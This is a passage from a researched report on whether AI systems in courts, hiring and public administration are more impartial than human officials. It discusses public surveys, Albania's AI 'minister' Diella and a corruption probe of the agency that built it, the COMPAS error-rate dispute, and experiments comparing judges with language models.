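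But distrust of officials doesn't necessarily make people want a machine. In another experiment, published in 2023, people chose between AI and human officials whose characteristics the researchers varied. They preferred officials from racial minorities to AI, and this preference was strongest among members of racial minorities. When the only officials available were from outside their own group, minority respondents had no clear preference between them and AI. For these respondents, hiring more representative officials would have been a better remedy than automation.

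Red-light enforcement is also an easy task for a machine. The light was either red or it wasn't, and drivers don't usually expect an officer to consider much else. A Black driver who prefers a camera to an officer at an intersection may not want a risk score at a bail hearing, where the judge has to predict what the defendant will do and the score may itself reflect years of unequal policing.

### Surveys about AI in courts and public services

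By the same reasoning, people who think the courts are unfair should be more supportive of using AI in them. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, found no sign of this in Germany. They surveyed 488 people in June 2025, using quotas to match the sample to the population on age, gender and education. Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both ask an AI for legal advice, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI settles the dispute without a human judge.

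Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the benefits of using AI for each task outweigh the risks. The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute, both slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint. It is odd that the two are so close, because a tenant can ignore bad advice from a chatbot but may have to accept a bad settlement, and European Union law treats only settling the dispute as a high-risk use.

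People's opinion of AI mattered most to their answers. Kieslich and colleagues asked whether AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and "generally unbiased", and combined the responses into one score. Each extra point on that five-point score went with about 0.3 points more support for letting AI settle the dispute. People's opinion of the German legal system made no detectable difference, and neither did their experience of discrimination in daily life, such as poor service in shops.

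This seems to contradict the idea that distrust of officials drives the preference, but the analysis could have missed an indirect effect because it compared people who held the same opinion of AI. If distrust of judges improves people's opinion of AI, and so makes them more willing to use it, this comparison would hide the connection. The experiments in which researchers varied the human officials are better evidence, because they show how people's preferences change in response.

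Highly educated people were more favourable to AI that settles disputes than the least educated were. Support for AI that gives legal advice was higher among older people, people further to the right politically and people with a medium level of education. Men and women did not differ reliably on either task. Together, these characteristics and opinions explained only about 11% of the variation in answers.

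Respondents also described the benefits and risks in their own words. For settling disputes, they mentioned saving time most often, then saving money. Some hoped for more neutral decisions, but Kieslich and colleagues describe this as a secondary benefit. The most common worry was that the AI would make mistakes, followed by the lack of a human element such as empathy. People who had just read about a machine replacing a judge were therefore thinking more about delays and legal fees than about prejudiced judges. The rent dispute in the story may have encouraged this, and people might mention neutrality more often if the story were about a criminal trial.

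The answers depend on the question in other ways too. Kieslich and colleagues cite a representative German survey of 71 uses of AI, by Brauner and colleagues, in which respondents considered "deciding on legal cases" very risky and of limited benefit. Other national surveys in Germany and the Netherlands found low approval for AI in the legal system. A bare phrase like "deciding on legal cases" may make people think of a murder trial, whereas the story was about an ordinary disagreement over a flat. The wording of the 2025 survey probably also raised support for AI, since it asked people whether they agreed with a statement in AI's favour, and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they read.

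Researchers have paid less attention to benefits offices and other public services. Of the 251 studies of public attitudes in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 21 dealt with public administration and 99 with AI in general. Someone who likes AI in general may be thinking of a search engine or a translation app, so a welfare agency can learn very little from that opinion about how its claimants would react to a risk score.

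Few people who answer these surveys have knowingly had a court or welfare agency use AI in their own case. Their opinions may not be very firm, which would help explain why question order swayed respondents in Stoeckel's survey.

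## Official records and studies of officials: why institutions choose AI

Ministers, agency heads and purchasing officers usually decide whether an agency buys AI, and they are rarely the people who answer surveys about it. The reason they give in public may not be their actual reason. A government might promise unbiased decisions because it believes AI will make them, because voters like the promise, or because it doesn't want to admit that its real reason is a budget cut.

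Nobody can observe a motive directly, but different motives should lead institutions to behave differently.

| Why an institution might adopt AI | What one would then expect to see |
|---|---|
| It sincerely believes that the machine is impartial | It measures bias in its old decisions, checks whether the machine reduces it, and gives the machine real influence |
| The public distrusts its officials, so it needs decisions that look impersonal | It adopts AI where distrust is greatest and publicises it, even if its own staff doubt that the machine decides better |
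| Its leaders want to avoid blame | It adopts AI for unpopular decisions and stays vague about who answers for mistakes |
| It wants to save money or has too few staff | It adopts AI for routine work with a heavy caseload, and measures time and cost |
| It is copying other bodies, or pleasing one it depends on | It adopts AI soon after its peers do, or when a funder is watching, whatever its own problems are |
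| A vendor persuaded it | Its reasons repeat the sales material, and it does little testing of its own |

Several of these can be true of the same institution. The first prediction also has a weakness, because a government that is certain a machine can't be biased will see no point in measuring bias. A failure to measure it is therefore evidence against a careful belief in impartiality, but not against a careless one.

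### Officials whom the public distrusts

The historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) is the best-known account of why distrusted officials turn to impersonal methods. Porter argued that much of the pressure on governments to use numbers came from politics, rather than from the success of numbers in the natural sciences, which is the usual explanation. He wrote that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Officials with secure authority can justify the route of a canal by their own judgment, but officials whom outsiders suspect of favouritism can't, so they bind themselves to a calculation that leaves little room for judgment.

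As evidence, Porter compares two groups of engineers. The French state's engineers had great prestige in the nineteenth century, and they used economic calculations without treating the results as binding. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dam and harbour projects against railways, power companies and rival agencies. Under that pressure, American officials turned cost-benefit analysis into a standard set of rules.

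On this account, officials need decisions that are hard to attack as favouritism, so they may turn to calculation even if they don't believe it decides better than they would. This implies that the agencies with the worst reputations gain most from automating, which fits the experiments in which people viewed a machine more favourably once they had a particular distrusted human in mind. But the public has the least reason to trust those agencies to build the machine.

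A railway company that disliked the Corps's cost-benefit figures could redo the calculations and dispute them in front of Congress. A company that loses a contract because of an AI's recommendation can do this only if the agency discloses how the system works. AI can therefore make a decision look impersonal without exposing it to the checking that cost-benefit analysis allowed.

### Blame

Christopher Hood, a political scientist, describes in *The Blame Game* (2011) how officeholders hand risky decisions to other bodies so that the public will blame those bodies instead. Software is convenient for this purpose because it can't dispute the blame. In 2020 England's exams regulator used a statistical model to set grades for pupils whose exams the government had cancelled because of the pandemic. The government dropped the results after an outcry, and Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told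 pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Not all the blame fell on the algorithm, though, as the head of the regulator had resigned the day before.

Experiments also suggest that the tactic may not work very well. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans how much they blamed a judge who had received advice from an algorithm. They found no support for their expectations that agreeing with the algorithm would reduce blame and disagreeing would increase it. Algorithmic advice affected blame no more than advice from other sources did.

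This doesn't rule out blame avoidance as a motive, since officials act on what they expect. Their expectation also has some basis, because people are often less angry about discrimination when an algorithm causes it. An algorithm may protect an agency that fears accusations of prejudice more than it protects a judge who fears an accusation of leniency.

### Money, and what officials say about bias

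Cost is a more ordinary explanation, and a strong one. Some schools use chatbots because they can't find enough counsellors. The UK Home Office described facial age estimation, software that guesses a person's age from a photograph, as its most cost-effective option for asylum seekers whose age is in doubt.

The tasks that agencies give to AI also suggest why they adopt it. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites an OECD mapping of AI systems used in government purchasing. It found that 54% of the systems helped with planning and other work before a tender (an invitation to companies to bid for a contract), and 31% helped with the tender itself. We would expect these proportions if agencies mainly wanted help with paperwork, but they don't prove it, because favouritism can enter at the planning stage too. For example, an official can write a specification that only a friend's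 company meets.

When asked why they adopt AI, officials probably overstate the wish to save money and understate the wish to avoid blame, because only the first is a respectable reason to give in a survey. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) surveyed 690 local officials in the United States and found that those who were more opposed to adopting AI were also more worried about bias in algorithms. The survey can't show which attitude came first, and people who dislike a technology for other reasons are usually ready to believe that it is biased as well.

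### Albania appoints a minister

Albania is an unusually good case because its government said outright that it wanted an impartial machine. The corruption it wanted to solve is also real. Brojka reports that prosecutors have brought cases against 30 former high officials and courts have convicted 10 officials of corruption.

In 2024, before the AI minister was appointed, parliament amended the procurement law to allow AI to help draft tender documents, support digital auctions, pause or restart a tender when a bidder complains, and monitor contracts. Brojka infers from these uses that the aim was to make administrators' work easier, not to open procurement to more public scrutiny.

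Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, put it in charge of public procurement. Before then it had handled 972,000 interactions and issued 36,000 documents, according to figures from his office published in TOL, an online magazine. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes Rama's promise of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". Rama also said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

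Rama seems to have had in mind both independence, meaning immunity to bribes and intimidation, and impartiality in the strict sense, meaning immunity to favouritism. In a January 2026 interview with the New York Times, recounted by Jakes in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, he said that completely fair dealings are hard in a country where everyone is related. Anyone who blames family ties for unfair dealings has an obvious reason to want a decision-maker without a family.

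The website had already given this reasoning some support. Jakes notes that online applications ended a system in which people paid bribes for documents and appointments. Issuing a birth certificate is a simple task, because the applicant is either entitled to it or not, so removing the clerk removes the opportunity for a bribe. But judging which of five companies would build the best tunnel takes discretion, and automating the decision gives that discretion to whoever designs the scoring.

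### The constitutional objection

Critics said at once that an AI can't be a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the word "minister" implies a physical person who is accountable to citizens, which an algorithm can't be.

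The president's decree of 15 September avoided the problem by leaving Diella off the list of ministers. It instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Three days later the government played a video in parliament in which the avatar asked lawmakers to judge it by its function and not its origin. The opposition had been shouting and banging on desks, and the session ended within minutes.

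The objection to the title led to a practical question. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and sarcastically suggested the programmer. Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption* sets this beside Rama's assurance that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. In a reply to journalists that TOL published in 2026, Rama's office later said that legal responsibility stays with the person or institution that uses the system.

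That answer is sensible, but it weakens the original promise of tenders that are 100% free of corruption. If officials still make the final decision, a bribed official can still choose the wrong company. A machine's ranking would be a useful safeguard if someone independent reads the record, because it would make that choice look odd, which might deter some officials.

### The agency that built it

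The government's information technology agency, AKSHI, developed Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that on 16 December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, including AKSHI's director and deputy director, in an investigation of the agency. Both were put under house arrest.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior people at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The article draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists.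 Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two company owners, but had not indicted anyone.

The investigation continued to grow in November 2026, when a former head of the state intelligence service faced new allegations of corruption and money laundering, according to Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026). Investigators suspect that money from the alleged scheme went to a company linked to one of the former chief's brothers in exchange for information and support. Another transfer, allegedly meant for a company linked to the other brother, was cancelled.

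This undermines the inference that because a machine can't take a bribe, its recommendations are safe from bribery. It doesn't show that Diella is biased, and the accused may be innocent. Researchers at U4, a centre that studies corruption, give the hypothetical example of a politician who manipulates a system's inputs so that it favours allies' businesses. The politician would only need to corrupt someone with access to the system's data.

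The agency also still has a role in procurement. In February 2026, with its director and deputy under investigation, it planned to put about €47.7 million of technology projects out to tender that year. Vox News' *Under the scrutiny of SPAK, AKSHI predicts 47.7 million Euros in investments* (2026) reported that the largest, worth roughly €12 million in 2026, was the modernisation of the public procurement system, with World Bank finance. Brojka understood that the agency would buy a different AI system for procurement, so the name Diella may be given to software that has little to do with the original chatbot.

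### The government's case

In November 2026 Rama presented a new model in which a central body handles purchases for the ministries. According to the speech, published by the Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the examination and evaluation of bids. It will also pull information about each company from more than 40 public registers, so that businesses no longer have to collect documents from different offices. People will still make the decisions. Fourteen months after naming Diella a minister, Rama said the government was ready to start building the system.

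Rama also argued that Albanian procurement is much cleaner than its reputation, and gave figures.

| | Albania | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures negotiated directly, with no prior notice | 2.4% last year | 31% in Albania in 2012 |
| Contracts with a single bidder, 2025 | 23% | 32.3% in the European Union |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the European Union |

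SIGMA, a joint OECD and European Union programme that reviews public administrations, also gave Albania 81 out of 100 for procurement, the highest score in its region.

These results are respectable, and critics of Diella should take them seriously. The fall in directly negotiated procedures is particularly large. But the comparison starts in 2012, and the system in which Diella is meant to supervise tenders doesn't exist yet, so the figures can't measure its effect. If anything, they suggest that ordinary reforms can achieve a lot without AI.

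The other two figures are weaker evidence about favouritism than they seem. A single bidder is a warning sign, but a tender with two bidders can still be fraudulent if they have agreed who will win or if someone has frightened off a third. Rama also acknowledged that small firms make up a different share of Albania's economy, and a small firm can still belong to a minister's relative.

In the same month, prosecutors sent the politician Belinda Balluku, 25 other people and two companies to trial over 10 procurement procedures for roads and other large projects, according to *Dosja e Belinda Ballukut/ SPAK del me njoftimin zyrtar* (2026). They had first announced a case against Balluku, then deputy prime minister, seven weeks after Diella's appointment. That case concerned a €190 million tunnel, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations*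 (2025). Balluku has denied any wrongdoing.

### Independent assessments

One supposedly independent finding in Diella's favour appears to be a mistake. The version of Jakes's article that circulates in Albania says experts at a German think tank found that the AI minister had improved the efficiency and impartiality of procurement decisions. *Albania's EU Accession Sprint* (Zweers, Bechev and colleagues, 2025), the policy brief it refers to, makes no such finding. The brief says Albania installed an AI minister "to enhance" efficiency and impartiality, which describes the minister's purpose, and the same sentence also calls Albania's compliance with European procurement standards uneven. That version of the article is partly a translation, which may have introduced the error.

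Brojka's assessment, published in May 2026 by the European Movement in Albania, is the most detailed. Brojka concludes that the claim that AI will reduce corruption in procurement is unsubstantiated. The amended law doesn't specify how an agency should monitor an AI system or which institution is liable when it goes wrong, and the government has not published an assessment of why it needs such a system. Brojka also warns that if hidden corruption decided some of the past tenders a system learns from, the system will learn to prefer the companies that corruption favoured and will make their next win look legitimate.

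A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed was more hopeful. The expert thought AI could limit the opportunities for outside influence on the people who review bids, and could prompt them with questions or replace vague grades such as "sufficient" with numbers. This is again Porter's mechanical objectivity, which comes from following rules, and it may well help. A fixed scoring sheet would provide some of the same benefit without AI.

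AHC and SCIDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society organisations, add that the government introduced Diella without a clear legal basis or a comprehensive assessment of the risks to human rights.

### What moved the Albanian government?

Porter's explanation fits best. The government chose a field where the public already suspected its officials, and gave the system a face, a traditional costume and a speech in parliament. The most important audience may have been the European Union, which Rama needs to convince, as the Army engineers needed to convince Congress. Albania wants to join the EU by 2030 and has to show progress against corruption first. Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on the region at King's College London, told the New York Times that Diella is Rama's way of showing the EU that the government is trying.

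Judging by Rama's remark about relatives, sincere belief probably contributed. But a government that mainly wanted impartiality would presumably worry about contracts awarded without competition. Zweers and colleagues report that Albania bypassed procurement procedures when it granted special investor status to Jared Kushner's investment company for a luxury island resort. According to TOL, Albanian law also exempts companies from the United Arab Emirates from standard procurement rules, and one of them got the contract for a $113.6 million camera network. Diella supervises tenders, so it can't detect favouritism in deals made without one.

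The evidence for blame avoidance is mixed. The decree made Rama personally responsible for the system, which someone avoiding blame would not want. But the communications professor Artan Fuga told DW that Diella served as a distraction, because the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy. Responsibility could also shift to junior officials, since one who follows Diella's ranking will be legally responsible for the result, perhaps without knowing how the system produced it.

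Convenience and cost have become more prominent since the launch. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the aims of using AI in procurement were automation, lower costs, transparency and better services. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama said at the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

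Imitation explains little here, because Albania went first, though other governments may now copy it. The boldest claims came from Prime Minister Rama rather than a vendor, and he hasn't entirely given them up. In Paris in November 2026, he said that Albania was aiming for procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance that decisions will remain human.

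Albania's case shows that a public promise of impartiality is weak evidence of motive, even when the person making it probably means it. But Albania is only one country, and its government is more theatrical than most, so the case can't establish why institutions in general adopt AI.

### Measuring impartiality before and after

An institution that adopts AI to make its decisions more impartial should measure bias in its past decisions before introducing the system, so that it can tell whether the AI helped. Albania's government, for example, could list the companies with ties to officials and count how often they won contracts over bids that were at least as good.

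A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, however. Suppose that connected companies win 40% of contracts in every ministry. The government then gives the system to half the ministries, chosen at random, and a year later connected companies win 30% of contracts there and 32% in the others. Looking only at the ministries with the system would suggest that it brought an improvement of 10 percentage points, when 8 of them came from something else. In Albania, the other cause could easily be the prosecutors, who are sending people to trial for rigging tenders just as the new system is due to arrive.

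Jakes writes that nobody can measure how much Diella has reduced corruption, because its purpose is to prevent corruption, not detect it. This is too pessimistic, because medical researchers routinely measure prevention by comparing people who got a vaccine with people who didn't. Measurement is impossible only if everyone gets the system at once and nobody recorded what happened before.

For a cheaper test, the government could submit the same bid under different company names, first to human evaluators and then to the AI, and see whether the scores change. Avery and her co-authors ran a similar test on job applications, which evaluators scored with and without names. This would not detect a specification written to suit one company, since it can favor that company without naming it. To find such specifications, someone would have to count how many companies could meet each one.

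The results will persuade few people unless the government also publishes its method for losing bidders and journalists to check. So far AKSHI has withheld technical details about Diella, citing national security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Some secrecy is reasonable for passwords and network defences, but it is much harder to justify for the criteria used to rank bids, which bidders normally learn in advance.

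The government should also say who can change the system. Diella runs on Microsoft's cloud service, under an agency that answers to the prime minister. A decree makes the prime minister responsible for Diella, and his ministers award many of the contracts. A company that lost a tender would want to know whether anyone in that chain had changed the scoring the week before.

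## Tests of the systems: are they more impartial than people?

The most direct way to test impartiality is to submit the same case twice, changing only a detail that should make no difference. Economists used this method to test employers long before researchers applied it to software. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a 1.6 percentage point advantage for White names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use that figure as a human baseline for language models.

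Researchers can also vary a dialect, a defendant's sex or signs of remorse. The method suits language models because researchers can run the same application under two names without the first run affecting the second. A judge who saw the same defendant twice would notice, so researchers have to give each version to different judges, and few judges volunteer.

But tests that change one detail miss some biases. The child-protection rule in the earlier example would treat a family the same under any surname, yet it flagged far more safe families in one group than in the other. To find that kind of bias, researchers compare error rates between groups, which requires knowing how each case turned out. They can also check whether a system is consistent by repeating a question or shuffling the order of the candidates.

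### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known comparison of error rates concerned COMPAS, a score that many American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Race is not one of its inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed records from Broward County, Florida, and reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. It also found that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk.

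Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for Black and white defendants, since about the same share of those rated high-risk in each group reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both sides could be right. The explanation uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

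- the prevalence, p, is the share of people who reoffend
- the precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend
- the miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag
- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

Suppose a group has N people. Then Np of them reoffend, and the tool correctly flags Np × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying by that fraction gives the number of false flags. Dividing the result by N(1 − p), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

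FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor is larger for the group in which a larger share of people reoffend, so that group must have a higher false positive rate. In the following invented example, both groups have a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40%.

| | Half reoffend (p = 0.5) | A quarter reoffend (p = 0.25) |
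|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Others flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Precision | 300 of 500, or 60% | 150 of 250, or 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 100 of 750, or 13% |

Someone who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. Unless a tool never raises a false alarm, developers can close this gap only by making flags more reliable for one group than the other, or by missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group.

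In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error by ProPublica had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main finding.

A more serious doubt is that the records may not measure reoffending at all, since police discover more offences where they patrol more. Some of the difference between 51% and 39% may therefore reflect differences in policing. If so, a tool can look equally precise for both groups because the same bias affects both the score and the data researchers use to check it.

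Philosophers disagree about which measure captures fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden holds that a score must mean the same thing for both groups, which favours Northpointe. Babic and Johnson King hold that a fair decision-maker cares equally about both groups, and they treat different ratios of false alarms to misses as a sign of unfairness. The tool in the table passes that test because it makes one false alarm for every miss in each group, but COMPAS fails because its errors were mostly false alarms for Black defendants and mostly misses for white ones.

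None of this shows whether COMPAS was more or less impartial than a judge. The formula applies to anyone who sorts defendants into risky and safe. A judge whose warnings were equally reliable for both groups, and who missed the same share of reoffenders in each, would also have unequal false positive rates.

### Risk scores compared with judges

A risk score can be compared with a judge only if both assess the same cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal courts. The tools are fairly weak predictors. Given one defendant who went on to offend and one who did not, six American pretrial tools would assign the higher risk to the one who offended 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

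People don't seem to predict reoffending better than algorithms do. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, lay people were about as accurate as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate than people in three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not find out after each guess whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback either.

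Judges also disagree with each other. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which outcomes varied enormously from judge to judge, even though the courts assigned the cases at random. An applicant's chances then depend partly on luck, which is unfair even if no judge is prejudiced.

The best evidence that an algorithm can improve on judges comes from bail decisions in New York, where judges must by law consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss court. But nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg and colleagues, estimates this by comparing lenient and strict judges, to whom courts had assigned cases at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and the behaviour of those defendants shows what similar defendants jailed by the strict judge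 would probably have done. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

In simulations, an algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

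The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too harsh with low-risk people whose current charge was serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their usual approach more consistently. At least part of the improvement therefore came from consistency, and an agency could get some of it by turning its best officials' habits into a checklist.

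These results don't carry over to every algorithm. Rambachan reanalysed the same data and found that an algorithm improved decisions if it replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes. Whether replacing them everywhere was better depended on how one weighs crime against jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points-based score in wide use, and found that following its recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues built a much more elaborate model than most courts use, so a court that buys an ordinary score can't assume the same benefits.

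### A language model and 31 judges

A ruling on a point of law cannot be checked against later events the way a prediction about reoffending can. Researchers who compare judges with language models on legal questions therefore look at what sways each of them.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In it, a military commander who had supplied an army that committed war crimes argued that he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

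Each judge in the experiment read a precedent that either accepted or rejected the commander's argument. Each also read about either a commander who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or one who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn considered these traits irrelevant to whether the commander was guilty.

The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the commander was unsympathetic, and the precedent made no reliable difference to their decisions. GPT-4o, which decided each of the four combinations 25 times, was about 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent favoured the commander, and his character made no reliable difference. They differed most when the commander was sympathetic but the precedent was against him. GPT-4o upheld that conviction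 every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so anyone checking those opinions for partiality would have found nothing wrong. This is a good reason to run experiments like this one.

Thirty-one judges is a small sample, and the 25 runs are more like repeated answers from one judge than answers from 25 judges. The sympathetic commander was a Croat and the other a Serb, so the judges may have been reacting partly to nationality.

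### Is it a merit to ignore sympathy?

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge. They argue that if following precedent and ignoring sympathy made GPT-4o better than the professionals, then the law students in the same experiment, who did the same, must be better judges too. This isn't very convincing, because students could be better than judges at ignoring an irrelevant trait and still be worse at most of the job.

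Their stronger argument is that real judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce an absurd or cruel outcome, and that a court that never did so might lose public support. But the judges in this experiment were more lenient towards the man with better manners, rather than correcting a harsh rule for everyone. That kind of mercy would disadvantage a defendant who is frightened, foreign or bad at expressing remorse.

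This appeal was about guilt, and the commander's conduct after the war hardly bears on that, so GPT-4o was right to ignore it, though Posner and Saran note that remorse might suggest he never had a guilty state of mind. Remorse is often relevant at sentencing or a parole hearing, and ignoring it there could be a serious fault. The fault might also be hard to correct. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, its decisions still did not favour the sympathetic commander.

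However, when GPT-4o was asked to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge, the commander's character did affect its answers.

Newer models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran ran four models that could read the full case documents, each at two randomness settings. In three of the eight tests the model favoured the sympathetic commander, in one it favoured the unsympathetic one, and in four it favoured neither. The newest of the four, Gemini 3 Pro, favoured neither commander at either setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because it read only summaries of the longest documents. But those cues were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

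### GPT-5 and the car accident

A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise in *Silicon Formalism* with a more ordinary one. They used an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and other non-financial harm. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, which pointed to the state where the accident happened, and others a looser standard, which pointed to the state where both parties lived. The experiment also varied which party was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

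GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, whereas the judges gave it 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed the law far more often, but in the experiment it was no more impartial between the two people than the judges were, because sympathy swayed neither GPT-5 nor the judges.

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran point out that the looser standard arguably allows a judge to choose the other state, so some of these apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also had only 50 minutes and worked without the clerks who would normally help them.

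Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, while GPT-4.1 did so only half the time. GPT-4.1 always followed the looser standard and never the fixed rule, apparently because it always chose the state where both people lived. A litigant could not have accused it of inconsistency or favouritism, but it ignored the law of one of the two courts.

### Changing only the name

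Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models as recruiters. They built pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The test for racial bias used 24,024 pairs per model. The test for sex bias used 48,048 pairs and covered 13 of the models.

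The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the human employers did. No later model significantly favoured White names, and nine of the 13 favoured Black ones. Most of the later models also favoured women. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Human employers (Kline, Rose and Walters) | White names, by 1.6 | – |
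| GPT-3.5-turbo | White names, by 2.12 | Men, by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, by 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names, by 1.04 | Women, by 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black names, by 0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The largest race gap among the later models was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the training developers use to make models behave well, which may have overcorrected before it improved. These models are not impartial either, because an applicant can still lose an interview over the race their name suggests. But only Llama-3.1-8B had a race gap clearly larger than the human employers' gap.

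Comparisons in percentage points can mislead, because the same gap matters more when few people succeed. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, a gap of about 3 points amounted to 50% more callbacks, since employers called back so few applicants.

An average gap near zero can also conceal many arbitrary decisions. The name changed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average, but individual applicants still got a different decision because of their name.

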